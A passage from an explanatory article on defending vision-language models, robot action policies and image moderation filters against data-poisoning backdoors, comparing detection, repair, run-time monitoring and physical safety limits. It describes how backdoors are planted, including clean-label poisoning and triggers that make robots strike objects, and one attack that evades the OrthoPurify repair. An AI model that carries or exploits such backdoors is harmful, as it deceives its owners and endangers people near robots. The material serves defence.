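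All six attacks used altered labels. Guo and colleagues discuss clean-label poisoning as a harder case and suggest amplifying the errors further, but they did not test this. The signal is probably weaker in a clean-label attack. A dirty-label attack adds captions about dogs to pictures without dogs, which teaches the model to write "dog" regardless of the picture. CBV leaves every caption unchanged, so "dog" appears no more often than before and always with a picture of a dog.

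HalluProbe takes about 32 minutes to test one LLaVA model and requires access to the model's parameters and word scores. It suits a captioning model or a planner that writes full sentences better than a filter that answers "Yes" or "No". It missed half of the backdoored models when Guo and colleagues cut the descriptions to 16 tokens. It can't test a VLA that outputs only movements, because there are no words to count.

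### Repairing the model

An owner can also try to remove a backdoor without confirming that one exists. The simplest method is clean fine-tuning, which continues training on trusted examples. It would fail in the toy model of the dog classifier because clean photographs don't change the trigger's weight.

Fine-pruning removes the parts of the network least active on clean pictures, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes the rest. That assumption may not hold for poison such as CBV's, which relies on features the model already uses to recognise people.

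Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, compared both methods with their own, OrthoPurify. They tested six attacks, all with altered responses, on two VLMs. The table gives the range of attack success rates that remained.

| Treatment | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
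| None | 82–100% | 92–100% | 96–100% | 97–100% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 28–98% | 88–99% | 5–96% | 0–94% |
| Fine-pruning | 1–87% | 0–98% | 1–97% | 0–100% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fine-pruning sometimes worked very well, but an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how much of the backdoor is left. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoors from Qwen3-VL's question answering, but it also made the model much worse at ordinary questions. In one case, its score on them fell from 84 to 9. A drop this large suggests that the training settings were too aggressive for that model. Gentler fine-tuning might have done less damage, but it might also have left more of the backdoor.

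OrthoPurify works on the change that fine-tuning made to the model's parameters. For each layer, the update $\Delta W$ is the fine-tuned parameter matrix minus the original one. A standard calculation splits this update into directions, ordered by how much of the change they account for. The owner then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model for eight steps on 64 clean examples and compares the main directions of the two updates.

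Most directions in a backdoored update lie within 30 degrees of the clean ones. A few are more than 70 degrees away, and Yang and colleagues argue that these carry the backdoor. OrthoPurify removes every direction beyond 50 degrees:

$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}$$

where $W$ is the fine-tuned matrix and the columns of $D$ are the directions to remove. As a check, the researchers removed the same number of directions at random. On average, between 37% and 71% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the type of attack, so it matters which directions go.

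In the main tests, none of the 24 repaired models wrote the attacker's phrase for any of 512 triggered pictures. The repair took 46 seconds on one graphics processor, while clean fine-tuning took about 25 minutes on two. Performance on ordinary inputs usually changed little, but one LLaVA model's question-answering score fell from 70 to 61. Yang and colleagues recommend the method as a precaution even for models that may be clean, although in their test it lowered an unpoisoned LLaVA model's question-answering score from 71 to 67. The other three clean models improved.

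OrthoPurify has strong results, but its test attacks were unlike CBV. They made the model write "you have been hacked lol", a phrase unrelated to the picture. CBV teaches the model to connect altered pictures of dogs with the word "dog", which is close to what ordinary training on dogs teaches. CBV's directions might therefore be closer to the clean ones, and OrthoPurify might fail to remove them.

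In one experiment, an attacker who controlled the training tried to evade the repair by adding a penalty that kept the update close to the clean directions. With the usual 50-degree threshold, the attack still succeeded more than 91% of the time after repair. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees reduced the success rate to zero and kept ordinary performance close to that of the unrepaired model. An owner worried about clean-label poison could try the lower threshold and monitor the score on clean examples.

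OrthoPurify may also be less effective at lower poisoning rates. Yang and colleagues poisoned at least 10% of the training data in each attack, while CBV used 5% and many classifier attacks used less than 1%. OrthoPurify inspects only the ten largest directions in each matrix, and a backdoor from less poison might account for too little of the change to be among them. When Yang and colleagues inspected only three directions, several of their own attacks survived.

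OrthoPurify also can't remove a backdoor that was already in the original model, because the subtraction leaves it out of $\Delta W$. This is a problem for anyone who fine-tunes a robot model that its developers trained on community recordings. The repair should come after the last round of training, since more training on the same poisoned data could restore the backdoor. When Yang and colleagues retrained repaired models on small poisoned datasets, the backdoor returned in both cases, but more slowly after OrthoPurify than after fine-pruning.

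For robots, *TMT* describes a repair called self-distillation. A frozen copy of the backdoored policy, the teacher, receives a normal camera view and outputs an action. A second copy, the student, receives the same scene with and without the trigger and learns to output the teacher's action in both cases.

In simulations of three attacks, this raised task success with the trigger present from almost zero to 92–96%. Without the trigger, success changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The owner needs to know the trigger to create the paired views, so the method is useful after an incident but not as a precaution. It doesn't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor, so it is a reasonable choice for clean-label attacks too, although the three attacks tested used false actions or tampered training.

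### Checking inputs while the model runs

Run-time defences look for the trigger's effects while the model is processing an input. The trigger must be in that input to activate the backdoor, whether the training labels were true or false. *HalluProbe* (Guo et al.) suggests that such defences may suit clean-label backdoors better than tests of the finished model. However, most of them rely on assumptions about the trigger, such as that it occupies one part of the picture or forces one fixed answer.

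STRIP, an older method, alters an input in several ways and measures how much the model's answer varies. If a trigger forces the same answer every time, the variation is suspiciously small. This doesn't suit robots well, because a backdoored policy may still choose different movements as the scene changes. In simulated tests on tasks new to the detector, *TMT* found that an adapted STRIP caught between 0.8% and 23% of triggered runs. The repeated calculations were also too slow for the real robot arm.

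CleanSight, presented at CVPR 2026, monitors a VLM's attention and intervenes when the pattern looks abnormal. Yang and colleagues ran it on two backdoored LLaVA models. It stopped a patch attack that replaced the whole caption, but an attack that inserted a phrase into an otherwise normal caption still worked 11.7% of the time. CleanSight increased the time per answer from about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds. An image filter could tolerate that delay more easily than a robot reacting to a moving scene, though the platform would pay for the extra computation on every upload.

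### Erasing the trigger from a robot's view

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, try to remove the trigger before the robot acts on it. Their method, Bera, starts from the image features recorded in successful runs. For each small patch of a new camera image, it calculates how far the features lie from that reference:

$$s_j=(b_j-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(b_j-\mu)$$

Here $b_j$ is the patch's feature vector, $\mu$ is the average of the reference features, and $\Sigma$ describes how they normally vary. A high score means the patch is unusual. Unusual patches can be harmless, so Bera selects only those that also receive strong attention in the network's deeper layers. An image-reconstruction model then fills in the selected patches from the surrounding picture, and the robot acts on the repaired image.

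Li and colleagues tested two VLAs on real robots, with tasks such as grasping a can and lifting a cube. The attacker had replaced the recorded actions with dangerous ones, such as hitting a teddy bear or the table. Covering 10% of the camera view with a checkerboard reduced attack success from 90–97% to 3–13%. Ordinary task success dropped by at most 3.3 percentage points, or one trial in 30.

A robot can avoid the attacker's action and still fail at its task. On one of the VLAs, the robot completed the correct task in 74% of triggered trials after Bera's repair, compared with 34% for the best competing method. Without Bera, it completed about 88% of ordinary trials. Bera therefore restored most of the robot's normal performance, at least when the trigger was large and obvious.

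A red bottle cap was harder to remove than the checkerboard, probably because it looked as if it belonged in the scene. Everyday objects used as triggers in clean-label attacks could be hard to remove for the same reason. If the robot also had to handle the trigger object, erasing it could make an ordinary task impossible. A faint pattern spread across the whole picture, like CBV's, would leave no single region to redraw.

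### Raising an alarm during a robot task

*TMT*'s detector, also called TMT, looks for unusual features inside the model and doesn't try to locate the trigger. It learns what is normal from runs of the suspect policy, using only runs that the owner knows to be trigger-free. One part learns what the model's input features normally look like, given those from the previous decision. The other learns how the features normally change from one layer of the network to the next. A large departure from normal in either part raises an alarm.

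The simulated tests used three attacks. BadVLA makes the robot fail, GoBA redirects it, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper at the wrong time. The detector was trained either on all the tasks or on three of ten, with the other seven held back for testing. The delay is counted in decisions, each of which gives the robot a short sequence of movements.

| Attack | Familiar tasks: detected / false alarms | New tasks: detected / false alarms | Average delay on new tasks |
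|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% / 1.6% | 100% / 0.6% | none |
| GoBA | 95% / 0.6% | 83% / 8.6% | 0.3 decisions |
| DropVLA | 100% / 1.3% | 74% / 0% | 5.7 decisions |

A clean-label backdoor would probably resemble GoBA or DropVLA more than BadVLA, because it can only make the robot perform normal behaviour at the wrong time. Detection on new tasks would then be nearer three-quarters than 100%, though no one has confirmed this with correctly labelled demonstrations. The difference between the columns also suggests that the detector suits a warehouse arm with a fixed set of jobs better than a household robot that gets new requests every day.

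DropVLA also shows why a high detection rate may not prevent harm. An alarm that comes almost six decisions late might stop the robot from repeating a mistake, but the robot could already have dropped a glass. At the false-alarm rate measured for GoBA on new tasks, a robot doing 1,000 runs a day would also stop 86 times for no reason.

The detector chooses which layers to monitor by examining a triggered run that it has already flagged on a familiar task. On new tasks, layer monitoring caught 74% of DropVLA runs and the detector's other part caught only 15%, so the detector could miss most attacks of this kind until it has chosen those layers.

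On a real arm, the detector caught every GoBA run in two new tasks and raised no false alarms. A general-purpose novelty detector did just as well using only the robot's position and movement data, although it had caught fewer than 1% of GoBA runs on new tasks in simulation. The real-arm test was evidently easier than the simulated one, so the detector's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform in harder conditions.

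### Limits around a robot

If a robot has a separate planner, its owner can have each written step checked before the robot moves. The checker could be a language model that receives only the user's instruction and the proposed step, so a visual trigger can't affect it directly. If the instruction is "move the cup" and the planner writes "pick up the knife", the mismatch is visible in the text. A second VLM could make a fuller check by using the image too, but it might have the same backdoor if the owner trained it on the same poisoned dataset.

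This check would be weakest for vague instructions such as "clear the table", which don't say whether the robot should pick up the knife. The owner could require a person to confirm before the robot handles certain objects, or let the planner choose only from a list approved for that job. Neither rule helps if the plan is correct but a backdoored vision model then directs the arm to the wrong object.

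With a single VLA, the remaining protection has to restrict the robot's movements. A separate controller can cap speed and force, keep the arm inside a marked workspace, and keep the gripper closed while it is high above a surface. These rules work even if the operator does not know the trigger, the poisoning method or whether there is a backdoor. They would have limited the damage from the collisions in the tests by Li and colleagues, but would not have stopped the arm in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* from putting the wrong cup on a plate, because every movement in that task was physically ordinary.

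For a robot arm working near people, physical limits should come before any backdoor detector, since they also protect against ordinary mistakes. Run-time detection is a useful addition where the tasks are fixed and someone can respond to an alarm. OrthoPurify may be worth trying on a planner that the owner fine-tuned from a trusted base model, since Yang and colleagues tested it on VLMs, but they did not test it on policies that output movements.

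### Second opinions for an image filter

A moderation service can delay a picture for a second while another model checks it, but a robot can rarely wait that long before every movement. The second model should be trained on different data and preferably use a different image encoder. If a trigger always gets violations past the first filter, and the second catches 41% of violations, as Llama Guard 4 did in Meta's tests on chatbot replies, the platform would still stop 41% of the triggered pictures.

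If each model wrongly flagged 9% of acceptable pictures, as Llama Guard 4 did, rejecting everything that either one flagged would block up to 18% of acceptable uploads. Sending the pictures they disagree on to human reviewers would avoid many of those errors but take more staff time. The disagreements could also help reveal a trigger. If only one model allowed a group of violent pictures, and they all had the same mark in the corner, that would suggest the mark is a trigger.

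The platform could also run the filter on both the uploaded file and a resized, compressed or slightly blurred copy. If the changes disrupted a faint trigger, the two verdicts might differ, which would give reviewers another warning sign. This check would add one model run per picture, and nobody appears to have measured how well it works against a clean-label backdoor in a filter.

Audits should include pictures that the filter allowed, but random audits are inefficient when triggered violations are rare. If one allowed picture in 10,000 were a triggered violation, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. User reports and disagreements between filters are better places to start, with a smaller random sample to catch what both miss.

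Appeals can help detect the opposite failure, in which a trigger makes the filter block harmless pictures. A reviewer who handles one appeal at a time may treat each as an isolated error. If the platform groups successful appeals by what the pictures have in common, it could notice that the filter keeps blocking pictures with the same flag or symbol. It could then test the suspected trigger by adding it to pictures the filter handles correctly and checking whether the verdict changes.
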